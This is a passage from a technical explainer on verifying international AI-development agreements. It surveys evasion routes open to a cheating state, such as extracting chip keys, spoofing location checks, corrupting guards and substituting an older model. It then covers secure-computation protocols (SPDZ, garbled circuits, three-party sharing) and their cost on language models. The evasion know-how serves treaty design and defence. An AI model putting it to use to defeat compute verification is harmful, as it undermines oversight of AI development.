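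The first layer is the most vulnerable because it relies on the prover's own chips to report what they did. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. Designers can't correct some hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

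Taps and sensors are separate devices, so states can design them for security and add them to existing data centres. Sensor readings are less precise. A chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its computing capacity, depending on the work and how engineers set it up, and its power consumption indicates this only indirectly. A prover could hide a small violation within the margin of error.

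Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but this is doubtful for taps and sensors if the prover can corrupt the guards. Both kinds of device are in the prover's building and need secure computers to analyse what they record. The same corrupt guards could let the prover bypass the taps and falsify the power readings.

The three layers that rely on people and intelligence depend less on the hardware. Tampering takes engineers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. A state could reduce the risk of a leak by using a small, carefully vetted team, and automation may reduce the number of people it needs. Baker and colleagues conclude that the hardware-based layers will probably remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress, while the personnel-based ones could provide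 some assurance with little preparation.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the prover is one of the most capable states, has physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars on evasion. They therefore have to plan for the physical attacks that the usual TEE model largely leaves out. They see TEEs as a possible way to evaluate models confidentially but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against such a state.

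A prover who stole a chip's secret key could defeat a check on the chip's location. In such a check, the chip would use the key to identify itself and answer timed signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer would limit how far the chip could be from that server. If the prover extracted the key, it could move the chip elsewhere and leave another device at the declared site to answer the signals.

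One remedy is to seal the AI chip and a secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tries to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. Each state would still need to be sure that the other had not built a backdoor into the processor or the enclosure.

They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers but not the much larger volume of data needed to train a model efficiently across many groups. The verifier would not need to see any code but would need to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

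According to Scher and Thiergart, more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Altering a chip's software or stealing its key would not change the count, but the count alone would not show what the chips were running.

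## How protocols are hardened against cheating parties

The prover could pass off 25 as its share of the score because the verifier had nothing to check it against. Cryptographers have four main ways to provide this check, and the same techniques can also stop a verifier from sending malformed messages. None of them prevents the prover from entering a model other than its real one or from quitting, since even the ideal official in the malicious-security definition allows both.

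### Making each party prove its messages

In the late 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a general way to turn a semi-honest protocol into one secure against malicious parties. Their method, now known as the GMW compiler, keeps the original instructions and makes each party prove that it is following them.

1. Each state commits to its input by publishing a hash of the input combined with a random number. The random number stops the other state from guessing. Without it, a state that received the hash of a number from 0 to 100 could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.
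2. The states jointly fix the random numbers that each will use. If the prover needs a random number from 0 to 100, it might pick 70 and commit to it. The verifier replies with 60, and the prover must use the sum modulo 101, which is 29. The prover chose 70 before it saw the 60, so it could not steer the result. The verifier never sees the 70, so it does not learn the result.
3. The states run the semi-honest protocol, and each message comes with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the instructions produce exactly this message from the sender's committed input, its agreed random numbers and the messages it has received.

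The first two steps leave only one correct message at each point in the protocol. In the treaty test, the prover's correct final message is 45. To send 25 instead, it would need a convincing proof of a false statement, which soundness rules out except with negligible probability. The second step also guards against a party that picks its "random" numbers non-randomly, a deviation that the semi-honest definition does not cover. The proofs must hide each state's secrets from a cheating opponent, so honest-verifier zero knowledge would not be enough.

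A cheater can still commit to a false input or stop sending messages. A prover that dislikes the number 29, for example, can break off the test but cannot replace 29 with a number it prefers.

In their survey *Concretely efficient secure multi-party computation protocols*, Feng and Yang (2022) explain that the compiler is too inefficient for practical use because it relies on generic zero-knowledge proofs for each step. Each proof has to cover all the cryptography used to produce the message. If the message is a garbled circuit, for example, the party garbling it with a widely used scheme calls a cipher-like function four times for each AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Each call is a computation with thousands of gates, and the proof would have to cover all of them. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks*,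 call the overhead of this approach prohibitive.

The compiler shows that any function the two states might want to compute can, in principle, be protected against cheating. A designer who chooses a semi-honest protocol for the treaty test therefore does so to save time or effort. The other techniques trade some of the compiler's generality for more efficient checks.

### Secret tags on hidden numbers

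SPDZ is the best-known protocol that protects secret-shared values with secret-keyed tags, or message authentication codes (MACs). *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, by Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, presented it in 2012. SPDZ remains secure even if all but one of the parties cheat, so two rival states could use it without a third party.

The tag is the hidden value multiplied by the key. If the key is 9, the tag on the score of 62 is 9 × 62 = 558, which is 53 modulo 101. Neither state may know the key, because a state that knew it could compute a valid tag for any score. Each state therefore picks its own share of the key at random, and the states also hold the tag as shares.

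| | Prover's share | Verifier's share | Total, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| Key | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Tag | 30 | 23 | 53 |

Tags add up the same way as the values they protect. If the states hold tagged shares of all 100 task results, each state adds up its shares of the results and of the tags, and the two totals give a correctly tagged score.

Suppose the prover again lowers the score by 20 to get 42. The correct tag for 42 is 9 × 42 = 378, or 75 modulo 101, so the prover also has to add 22 to the tag. That correction depends on the whole key, and the prover knows only its own share, 4. The verifier's share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each possibility requires a different correction, so the prover can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

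The states check the tag without revealing the key. After they have exchanged their shares of the score, each state computes

(share of the tag) − (announced score) × (share of the key), modulo 101.

If both states are honest, their two results add up to zero modulo 101. The prover gets 30 − 62 × 4, which is 85, and the verifier gets 23 − 62 × 5, which is 16, so the sum is 101. If the prover instead sends 25, the announced score is 42 and the verifier gets 15. The prover then needs to produce 86, but its own calculation gives 64, and it does not know the difference of 22.

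If the verifier announced its 15 first, the prover could answer with 86. Both states therefore commit to their results before either reveals its own. In this version, both states learn the score. If only the verifier should learn it, the states can run the check on the score plus a random tagged number, so that the prover sees only a meaningless total.

A full test would reveal many masked intermediate values, and checking each one separately would be slow. Instead, the states choose random multipliers after the values are fixed, multiply each value by one of them, and check the tag on the sum. A cheater would pass only if its errors canceled out in the sum, which it could not predict.

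SPDZ leaves this check until the end of the computation. In the original version, the states commit to the numbers the check needs and then reveal the key. By that point, knowing the key no longer helps a cheater, but the states cannot use it again. Feng and Yang describe the version shown above, in which the key stays secret.

A 1 in 101 chance of cheating successfully is far too high for a treaty. Damgård and colleagues tested SPDZ with 64-bit numbers, for which a random guess at the tag succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The hidden values can be smaller, since even a single bit can have a long tag.

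### Preparing for multiplication

Most of the work in SPDZ comes from multiplication. Before the test, the states prepare random "triples", which are tagged shares of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that *c* = *a* · *b*. Neither state knows any of the three. To multiply two hidden numbers *x* and *y*, the states reveal only the differences *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*. They then compute shares of the product from

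*x* · *y* = *c* + *d* · *b* + *e* · *a* + *d* · *e*.

For example, suppose the hidden numbers are 6 and 7 and the triple is 2, 5 and 10. The states reveal the differences 4 and 2, and the formula gives 10 + 20 + 4 + 8 = 42. Neither state learns anything about the 6 or the 7 from the differences, because *a* and *b* were random. Each triple can be used only once, because if the states used it again for two other numbers, they could compare the revealed differences and learn how far those numbers were from 6 and 7.

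A cheater can corrupt a triple while the states are preparing it, so that *c* is wrong. The states detect this by "sacrificing" a second triple, which they use to check the first and then discard. They pick a random number *r* after both triples are fixed, then combine the triples so that the result is *r* times the error in the first minus the error in the second. Two correct triples give zero. If the first is off by 3 and the second by 12, the result is zero only when *r* is 4, which again has a 1 in 101 chance of happening with the small numbers used here.

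The states could prepare the triples weeks in advance, since the triples do not depend on the model or the tasks, but they would need a very large number. A typical language model uses every weight at least once for each token it processes, so a model with a billion weights would use about a billion triples per token, unless the states used special methods for multiplying whole tables of numbers. In tests by Damgård and colleagues, preparing a multiplication took about 260 times as long as carrying it out. Much of the later research has focused on this preparation stage. For example, *Overdrive* (Keller, Pastro and Rotaru, 2017) uses a simpler kind of encryption that supports only addition.

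A cheater can still make the check fail on purpose. SPDZ then stops without identifying the cheater, as Damgård and colleagues point out. With only two parties, an honest state can tell that the other cheated or that something malfunctioned, but it cannot prove this to anyone else. If the prover sent 25, each state could accuse the other, and an ally looking at the failed check could not tell which was lying. A treaty that punishes cheating may therefore also require each state to sign its messages and have a way to prove later which message was false.

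### Checking a garbled circuit by sampling

Tags on shares do not stop a prover from writing a garbled circuit that always outputs "within the limit". The verifier can guard against this by demanding many copies of the circuit and inspecting some of them, a technique called cut-and-choose.

The prover garbles the agreed circuit many times, using fresh keys for each copy. The verifier picks some copies at random, and the prover reveals all their keys so the verifier can check that these copies compute the agreed function. The verifier then discards the opened copies, because their keys no longer hide anything, and runs the test on the rest.

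Suppose the prover makes ten copies and the verifier opens five. In early versions, the verifier accepted the answer that most of the remaining copies gave. A cheating prover would need three bad copies, all among the five left unopened. The verifier can choose which five to open in 252 ways, and 21 of them leave all three bad copies unopened, so the cheating succeeds one time in twelve.

The verifier cannot safely halt when the copies disagree, because halting could reveal whether a given task is on its list. Taking the majority answer avoids this but requires more copies. *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2016) introduced a method in which the prover succeeds only if every copy the verifier runs is bad. If the verifier opens five of ten copies, the prover has to guess exactly which five it will keep, which lowers the prover's chance of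 success to 1 in 252.

According to Feng and Yang, the most efficient protocols of this kind need about 40 copies of the circuit to limit a cheater's chance of success to one in a trillion. The two states must therefore build and send roughly 40 times as much circuit data for a single run. They would need fewer copies per run if they ran the same circuit many times with different inputs, as in a treaty test that gives one model 100 tasks.

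Besides passing the circuit checks, the prover must show that it enters the same model into every copy. The verifier also needs protection against false keys for its own input, which the prover could otherwise use in the selective-failure trick to learn individual bits of the task list.

### Writing one garbled circuit together

Authenticated garbling avoids the extra copies by having the two states produce a single circuit together. Wang's *Authenticated Garbling* explains that the states first generate authenticated random data, which does not depend on the function, and then use this data to build the circuit.

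Part of this data is a random "mask" bit for each wire, which flips the wire's real bit only if the mask is 1. Each state contributes a share of every mask, so neither knows its value. If the final wire carries a 1, meaning "over the limit", and its mask is also 1, the verifier sees a 0 as it works through the circuit. The prover therefore cannot tell which row of the last gate's table stands for which result.

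Each row also contains the prover's half of the masked result, with a tag that the prover can forge only by guessing. If the prover changes that half, the tag no longer matches and the verifier stops. The prover could damage one row of a table and see whether the verifier stops, but it would learn nothing about the task list, because which row the verifier decrypts depends on the random masks. At the end, the prover sends its half of the mask on the final wire. This half also needs a tag, because a false one would turn "over the limit" into "within the limit".

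Authenticated garbling moves much of the work to the preparation stage, in which the states generate the masks, tags and multiplication triples for single bits. It uses the same secret key for the tags and for the keys on the circuit's wires, which saves work because much of the data that authenticates the masks can go straight into the circuit. *A New Paradigm for Practical Maliciously Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Wang, 2018) reports that a later version is essentially as efficient as the best semi-honest protocol, but this comparison leaves out the preparation.

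Cui and colleagues developed a variant in which each state writes a circuit for the other to evaluate, and the states compare the two runs. In older protocols of this type, a cheater could learn one bit of the other side's secret, for example by writing a circuit that gave a different answer only if a certain task was on the list. Their variant prevents this by checking every wire instead of only the final result.

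As with SPDZ, a cheater in these protocols cannot alter the result undetected but can still supply a false model or force the test to stop.

### Adding a third computing party

The checks take much less work if a third party joins the computation and at most one of the three cheats. In replicated secret sharing, the score is the sum of three random-looking numbers, and each party holds a different two of them. The score of 62 could be split into 20, 75 and 68, which add up to 163, or 62 modulo 101.

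| Party | Numbers it holds |
|---|---|
| Prover | 75 and 68 |
| Verifier | 20 and 68 |
| Third party | 20 and 75 |

The verifier needs the 75 to learn the score, and both the prover and the third party can send it. If the prover subtracts 20 and sends 55, the third party still sends 75. The verifier sees that the numbers differ and rejects the result. This check needs no tags or keys. When there are many numbers, one party can send them and the other can send just a hash of them to save bandwidth.

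The verifier cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the prover or the third party lied, so the fast protocols usually just stop.

Multiplication also takes little computation and communication. The product of two hidden numbers, each split into three, is the sum of nine smaller products. At least one party holds both factors of each smaller product. Each party calculates three of the nine, adds them up, masks the total and sends one number to another party. A cheater can add an error to the result but learns nothing about the secrets by doing so, according to Feng and Yang. The parties therefore only have to check that the products are correct.

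In 2018, Koji Chida and colleagues did this by running each multiplication twice and comparing the results through a related calculation. Feng and Yang report that this doubles the communication. Elette Boyle and colleagues later reduced the overhead to almost nothing for large computations. Their method works because any two parties together hold every number that the remaining party used. In the table, the verifier and the third party each hold one of the prover's two numbers, 75 and 68, so together they can check a short proof that the prover multiplied correctly without either seeing both numbers. The data needed for the check grows with the logarithm of the number of multiplications, so going from a million multiplications to a billion increases it by only about half.

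Designers can also add such checks to an existing system. *Efficient Multiparty Computation Secure against Covert and Active Adversaries* (Pankova, 2017) describes a way for the three servers of Sharemind, the platform behind one of the satellite calculations, to verify one another's work. If the servers check once at the end, they can catch a cheater after the fact, which should deter a party that fears exposure. If they check after every round, the protocol becomes secure against malicious servers. Both versions require a majority of the servers to be honest.

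### What happens if two parties collude

Suppose the third party secretly works for the prover. Both send 55 instead of 75, the verifier's check succeeds, and the total is 20 + 55 + 68 = 143, or 42 modulo 101. The model passes with the same false score as in the original attack. Any two of the three parties can also pool their numbers to read the remaining party's secrets.

The low-overhead checks therefore depend on no two parties colluding. Three parties could avoid this assumption by running SPDZ, but they would then need tags and triples again.

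The cryptographic literature leaves the choice of a third party to whoever uses the protocol. For two rival states, that choice might be the hardest part of the design. A third party based in a neutral country may still be under another state's control, as Crypto AG was in Switzerland while the CIA secretly owned it. An international agency can also be compromised, as when American intelligence used the UN's inspection teams in Iraq without the commission's knowledge. A private company has to answer to the government of the country where it operates.

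On its own, the third party sees only random-looking numbers, so it does not need to be friendly to both states or trusted with their secrets. A state that distrusts both rivals might be suitable, especially if a violation by either would harm it. Most importantly, each rival must believe that the other could not bribe, threaten or hack the third party. A state that depends on one of the rivals for defence or trade would probably not qualify.

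More outsiders would make collusion harder. With five computing parties, an honest-majority protocol tolerates two cheaters, so a rival would have to recruit two of the three outsiders to break it. With seven, it would have to recruit three of the five. But this works only if the outsiders are independent. If each rival nominates an ally and they agree on one neutral party, the prover and its ally already make up two of the five parties. Security then depends on whether the neutral party colludes with them, as it would with only three parties.

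Adding parties to replicated sharing also increases the amount of data, from 3 numbers per secret with three parties to 10 with five and 35 with seven. Other sharing methods avoid this growth, and Feng and Yang note that designers generally prefer them for larger groups.

A third party could also have a smaller role. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a group of servers does the calculations and a third party settles accusations. If a server cheats, the third party confirms this and releases a key that lets the other servers recover the cheater's share and finish the calculations. Unlike SPDZ, this protocol identifies the cheater and can still deliver the result.

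Wang and colleagues' design would be less useful for two states, because it guarantees a result only if at least two servers are honest. A single remaining server that received all the others' shares could read the secret inputs. If the prover cheated in the treaty test, releasing its share would give the verifier everything it needed to reconstruct the model. The third party could identify the cheater, but the states would have to abandon the test. The design also assumes that the third party is semi-honest, so the states would have to trust it to follow the protocol, which they don't trust each other to do.

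### Protecting only one side

Some protocols for secure inference save work by guarding against cheating by only one party. The most prominent are Muse and its faster successor, SIMC. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes how both work and improves on them. All three protocols protect a model's owner from a malicious client but assume that the owner's server follows the protocol.

These protocols put tags on hidden values, as SPDZ does, but the server alone chooses the key, whereas in SPDZ neither party knows it. In the treaty test, the prover would be the server and would know that the key is 9. A verifier that altered its share between two layers of the model would still have to guess the right correction to the tag, but a prover that lowered the score by 20 could calculate the correction, which is 22. The tag therefore gives the verifier no assurance about the score.

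Trusting the server also reduces the number of garbled circuits needed. Neural networks alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The protocols do the multiplication on encrypted data and use a garbled circuit for ReLU. The server writes the circuit, and one copy is enough because the protocols assume the server writes it honestly.

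To show that it evaluated the circuit correctly, the client returns the result with a hash of the key it obtained for the final wire. It cannot produce the key for a different result, so a false answer does not match the hash the server expects. SIMC also checks that the client feeds the circuit the same share it received from the previous layer. This prevents the tampering between layers that let the client extract weights from the semi-honest protocols.

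Xu and colleagues reduce the overhead further by moving most of the ReLU calculation out of the garbled circuit. The circuit computes only whether a number is positive, and a more efficient protocol then multiplies the number by 1 if it is and by 0 if it isn't. This makes the circuit about two-thirds smaller. Both sides still have to know the model's architecture, as in EzPC.

Two rival states would not both be protected if they ran SIMC and then a protocol that guards against a malicious server, such as *Fusion*, by Dong and colleagues. The verifier could steal the prover's weights during the second run, which would protect only the verifier. SIMC might be suitable if the two states jointly guarded the prover's server and could be sure it ran the agreed software. Otherwise, they need a protocol that protects both in the same run.

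## What the upgrade costs in time and communication

Computing on secret data is slow even when nobody cheats, and protection against cheating makes it slower. Rajore and colleagues measured the semi-honest case in 2024 on Llama2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. In their test, Lambada, the model guesses the last word of a passage. They used two cloud machines, each with one Nvidia H100 chip, joined by a link of 24 gigabits per second.

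Without protection, one machine took 0.053 seconds per sample. With EzPC, the two machines took 12.27 seconds, about 230 times as long. At that rate, the full set of 5,153 samples would take about 17.6 hours instead of less than five minutes. The machines would exchange about 199,000 GB, or 39 GB for each guessed word.

The slowdown was about 600-fold for an image classifier, 960-fold for the small language model BERT-base and 1,460-fold for Airavata, a Hindi language model. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, sending the data for the Llama2-7B run would take between nine and eighteen days, depending on how evenly the traffic flowed in the two directions.

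A treaty test with 100 tasks this short would take about 20 minutes, which an inspector could easily accept. But two states on their own could not expect this speed. EzPC ran a protocol called Sigma, which needs a trusted third party to prepare and hand out keys before the computation starts, as Cheng, Xia and colleagues point out in *Mosformer*.

### Semi-honest language models in 2025

Cheng and colleagues also tested more recent semi-honest systems on GPT2-base, a model with roughly 124 million weights, using an input of 64 tokens. BumbleBee, which needs only the two parties, took 124 seconds on a local network and exchanged 2.8 GB. SHAFT took 116 seconds including preparation, but it relies on a trusted third party. Ditto's developers report a time of 29 seconds for their system, in which three parties compute together.

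BumbleBee took about ten times as long as EzPC on a model more than fifty times smaller. Part of this gap comes from hardware, since Rajore and colleagues used H100 chips while Cheng and colleagues describe their set-up in terms of ordinary processor threads. Sigma's trusted helper also accounts for part of it. For two states without such a helper, two minutes for a model the size of GPT2-base is the more realistic starting point.

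### The measured upgrade for three parties

The clearest figures for upgrading a language model come from Mosformer, a protocol that Cheng and colleagues built to withstand one malicious party out of three. They then removed its checks to get a semi-honest version. The two versions share the same design and code, so the differences in time and communication between them come from the checks. The table gives the results for GPT2-base. The local network carried 5 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.4 milliseconds, and the long-distance network carried 400 megabits per second with a delay of 40 milliseconds.

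| | Semi-honest | Malicious | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation, local network | 33.0 s | 54.8 s | 1.7 times |
| Computation, local network | 5.7 s | 17.4 s | 3.0 times |
| Preparation, long distance | 419 s | 678 s | 1.6 times |
| Computation, long distance | 65 s | 175 s | 2.7 times |
| Data sent in preparation | 20.2 GB | 33.7 GB | 1.7 times |
| Data sent in computation | 0.45 GB | 3.07 GB | 6.8 times |

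Over the two stages combined, a run protected against a cheating party takes 1.8 to 1.9 times as long and transfers 1.8 times as much data as one without that protection. The results for BERT-base are similar.

An upgrade can look fast or slow depending on which stage a paper reports. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that Mosformer, their malicious protocol, is faster online (after the inputs arrive) than existing semi-honest systems. This is true of BumbleBee, which took 124 seconds on a slower local network, against 39 for Mosformer. But Mosformer needed another 274 seconds of preparation, so its total was about two and a half times BumbleBee's. States could do the preparation the week before an inspection, but they would still have to pay for the machines and the bandwidth.

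In these measurements, distance slowed the computation more than the upgrade to malicious security did. The malicious protocol took 72 seconds in total on the local network and 853 seconds on the long-distance one, almost twelve times as long. Two states could avoid most of this delay by putting their computers in the same building, but each would then have to guard its machine on a site where the other side's staff were also present.

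The protected model is also slightly less accurate, because the protocol rounds numbers more coarsely. On one language task, BERT-base scored 89.1% under Mosformer's fastest settings and 90.6% without protection. Errors of this size could move a treaty score from 51 to 50, turning a violation into a pass. More precise arithmetic, which the states could use instead, reduced the accuracy loss to 0.4% but made the protocol slower.

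### Protecting only the model's owner

Muse and its successors are cheaper because they guard against a malicious client and trust the server. Their published results cover small image classifiers.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues found that the online stage of Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as that of Delphi, the semi-honest protocol they based it on, and sends 1.4 times as much data. Muse is 13.4 to 21 times faster overall than earlier protocols that also resist malicious clients, and sends 2 to 3.6 times less data.

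The factor of about two excludes the preparation stage. In a talk on Muse, Lehmkuhl and colleagues acknowledged a 20-fold communication overhead in that stage. This overhead must be relative to Delphi, since Muse sends less data than rival protocols with malicious security. Fang and colleagues put Muse's computation and communication at about 15 times Delphi's.

Later work has removed much of this overhead. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol advertised as protecting against malicious clients "at semi-honest cost". The *Artifact Appendix* published with the software reports 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and up to 11.4 times the speed. If Muse sends 15 to 20 times as much data as Delphi, SIMC would send slightly less than Delphi. This estimate combines comparisons from separate experiments, so it is only a rough check, but it is consistent with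 the claim.

Fang and colleagues' own system, CRISP, is faster still. On a seven-layer network that sorts small images into ten classes, they measured both systems on a laptop-class processor over a local network:

| | SIMC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 32.8 s | 16.4 s |
| Online time | 34.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Data sent in preparation | 4,063 MB | 78 MB |
| Data sent online | 2,244 MB | 136 MB |

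Fang and colleagues did not measure a semi-honest version, so their results show that protection is taking less time and communication, but not how much it adds to those of a semi-honest protocol. They also save some time by leaving out one of two checks in an earlier protocol. The omitted check stops a client from learning whether all the values in part of the network are zero, and they consider all-zero values very unlikely in a real model. The prover's cryptographers would need to agree with that argument before accepting the faster version.

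SIMC's online time and communication also depend on the type of computation. The linear layers, which multiply by the weights, took 94% of the time because multiplying encrypted numbers is slow. The non-linear layers accounted for 94% of the data because garbled circuits are large. Those 2,109 MB took little time to send on the local network, but at 100 megabits per second they would take almost three minutes, and the non-linear layers would become the bottleneck.

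Language models use more complicated non-linear functions than these image classifiers. Cheng and colleagues report that in Privformer, an earlier three-party system with malicious security, comparing hidden numbers took about half of the running time on a local network and over 80% on a long-distance one.

### Full protection between two parties

Two rival states without a third party need a system that protects both sides at once. Cheng and colleagues describe this as an open challenge for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Every two-party transformer system they list is semi-honest, so the best evidence about the extra time and communication needed comes from simpler computations.

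MP-SPDZ is free software that can run the same program under dozens of protocols. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, chose it to compare MPC protocols because the shared code makes it easier to attribute differences in speed to the protocols. A 2020 benchmark used MP-SPDZ on cloud machines in the same location to train a small statistical model with ten input features on 1,280 examples, which takes just over a million multiplications.

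| Parties | Arithmetic | Semi-honest | Malicious | Increase in time | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, one may cheat | 64-bit | 0.62 s, 62 MB | 11.1 s, 249 MB | 18 times | 4 times |
| Three, one may cheat | 128-bit prime | 4.4 s, 245 MB | 11.1 s, 566 MB | 2.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Two, one may cheat | 64-bit | 27.5 s, 8.2 GB | 973 s, 109 GB | 35 times | 13 times |
| Two, one may cheat | 128-bit prime | 267 s, 41 GB | 2,337 s, 226 GB | 9 times | 5 times |

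Adding a third party affects running time more than the type of adversary does. The maliciously secure version finished in 11 seconds with three parties, faster than the semi-honest version with two. It took 973 seconds with two parties, almost 90 times as long. Honest-majority protocols don't need the oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption that two-party protocols use to prepare their multiplications.

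The table also shows that a large increase does not always mean a slow protocol. Both three-party malicious versions took 11.1 seconds, but one increase is 18-fold and the other 2.5-fold because the semi-honest version behind the 18-fold increase was much faster.

Protecting only against covert adversaries would not have saved much time in this benchmark. A two-party version with covert security took 1,174 seconds, about nine times as long as its semi-honest counterpart and longer than the faster of the two versions with malicious security.

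The satellite calculation by Brandon and colleagues slowed down even more, by a factor of about 130, when they switched from semi-honest to malicious two-party security on small space-rated computers. No single multiplier is therefore reliable for estimating the slowdown on a new task. De Viti and colleagues found no protocol that was best at everything. Among maliciously secure protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority, one that works on single bits was fastest at comparing and sorting numbers. Another, which prepares multiplication triples efficiently, was fastest at multiplying tables of numbers, and a neural network needs both comparisons and multiplications.

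De Viti and colleagues also found that a maliciously secure protocol can be faster than a semi-honest one when the link is slow. At 1 gigabit per second, the lowest bandwidth they tested, a maliciously secure three-party protocol compared numbers faster than a semi-honest garbled circuit, because the circuit required sending much more data.

In *Honorific Security*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues propose a faster arrangement in which two parties compute alone and an outside arbiter checks the evidence only if one accuses the other. They report that their garbled-circuit protocol runs up to 13.3 times as fast as the best maliciously secure protocols and almost as fast as semi-honest ones, even with arbitration time included.

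The saving comes with a serious weakness for a treaty. The security definition allows a cheater to learn the other party's input and choose that party's output, as long as the arbiter can identify the cheater afterwards. A cheating verifier could therefore obtain the model's weights. The arbiter could prove the cheating, but the prover could not get its secret back. The design might suit states that fear being caught cheating more than they value the other side's secret, which is unlikely if the secret is a leading AI model.

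### An illustration with Llama2-7B

If these factors applied to the Llama2-7B run, the low estimate would multiply both time and data by 1.8, Mosformer's total. The high estimate would multiply time by 35 and data by 13, the factors for two parties with 64-bit arithmetic in MP-SPDZ.

| | Semi-honest | Low factor | High factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,153 Lambada samples, time | 17.6 hours | 32 hours | 26 days |
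| 5,153 Lambada samples, data | 199,000 GB | 358,000 GB | 2.6 million GB |
| 100 tasks of the same length, time | 20 minutes | 37 minutes | 12 hours |
| 100 tasks of the same length, data | 3,900 GB | 7,000 GB | 50,000 GB |

Nobody has measured either upgrade on a model of this size. The high column is probably too optimistic for two states alone, because the semi-honest run used a trusted helper. Removing the helper would add preparation work, and the checks would add more. But a protocol designed for transformers should do better than general-purpose software, as Muse did for image classifiers.

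Even so, 12 hours is a reasonable time for a treaty inspection. The larger obstacle to running a short test on a model of this size is that no one has yet built a maliciously secure two-party protocol that can do it.

### Larger models, longer tests and training

The obstacles grow quickly with the size of the model. A model with a trillion weights would be about 140 times as large as Llama2-7B. If time grew in proportion, the 100 short tasks would take two days with semi-honest security, almost four days with the low factor and 71 days with the high one. Time may grow more slowly, since Llama2-7B took only nine times as long as BERT-base in Rajore and colleagues' tests, despite being about sixty times as large. But it needed almost fifty times as much communication per sample, so communication would become a larger problem as models grew.

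The length of the task matters even more. A Lambada sample requires the model to guess only one word, but many dangerous abilities appear only when a model works on a problem for hours, writing code, running it and correcting mistakes. Suppose each task requires the model to write 100,000 tokens. Llama2-7B under EzPC would take about 3.4 hours per task if each token took a hundredth as long as a 100-token sample, and 14 days if each token took as long as a full sample. The actual time is probably in between, since models can reuse earlier computation but have to take account of a growing text.

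One hundred such tasks would therefore take between two weeks and four years with semi-honest security, and between sixteen months and more than a century with the high factor. The states could run tasks in parallel on many pairs of machines, which would reduce the waiting time but not the total computation or communication. They would also have to decide where to run the model's tools. If the model's commands ran on an ordinary computer, whoever operated it could read them and might work out the secret task. If the tools also ran inside the protocol, it would need more computation and communication.

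Cheng and colleagues conclude that running inference on modern large language models under cryptographic protection "remains impractical at present". Training is much further out of reach. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. At the semi-honest speed of 12.27 seconds per 100 tokens, one pair of H100 machines would need about 7,800 years just to run the model once over that text, without the calculations that adjust the weights. To verify training, states would have to rely on checking random samples of committed records, as several of the monitoring proposals do.

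### Secure hardware and proofs are cheaper in different ways

Secure hardware adds little to the running time. When Rajore and colleagues switched their H100 chip to confidential mode, Llama2-7B slowed down by about 1%, from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds per sample. The overhead was larger for small models, reaching 18% for BERT-base. On the same samples, EzPC took more than 200 times as long as the trusted chip. These figures are from 2024 and apply to the first generation of Nvidia chips with this feature.

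This comparison leaves out most of what the states would have to pay for under a treaty, such as the guards, seals and inspections that stop either state from tampering with the secure hardware chip. With MPC, they would pay for computers and cables instead.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover runs the model normally and then does extra work to construct the proof. The two states do not have to exchange messages at every layer, as they do in MPC, so a slow connection does much less harm. There is also no semi-honest version to upgrade, since any such proof already has to withstand a cheating prover. If the verifier is willing to reveal a new set of tasks at each inspection, a proof avoids the heavy communication that MPC requires.

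### What states could afford now

The last step of the treaty test, adding up 100 hidden results and comparing the total with 50, takes very little computation. In De Viti and colleagues' tests, a malicious three-party protocol compared 250 pairs of very large numbers in less than 0.15 seconds. Running the model takes most of the time and communication, so any verification task that doesn't involve running it is a good candidate for malicious security.

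For example, suppose the prover has a secret record of how many hours each of its 100,000 AI chips ran, and the verifier has secretly chosen which chips to audit. The verifier wants the total hours for those chips, to compare with readings from its own sensors. The two states can multiply each chip's hours by 1 if the verifier chose it and by 0 if not, then add up the results. A calculation of the same form and size on MP-SPDZ took two parties about 15 minutes with malicious security, compared with one minute for the semi-honest version of the same protocol. Each party sent about 73 GB. That protocol worked on single bits, which De Viti and colleagues found to be a poor choice for this kind of sum, so the states could probably do it faster.

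Small models are also practical if the states can agree on a third party. The verifier might have a secret classifier the size of BERT-base that recognises signs of forbidden work in the prover's activity records. With Mosformer, checking one record of up to 128 tokens would take about 135 seconds on a local network and transfer 72 GB of data, including preparation. Checking a random sample of 60 records would take a little over two hours, and the sample would very probably include a violation if 5% of all records contained one.

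## What protection against malicious parties still leaves open

Suppose the two states build a version of the treaty test that is secure against malicious parties on both sides. The prover owns the model that completes 62 of the 100 dangerous tasks, but it also has an older model that completes only 30. The prover can still cheat through input substitution, by entering the older model and following every instruction. The verifier receives a score of 30, all the tags and proofs are valid, and the prover passes.

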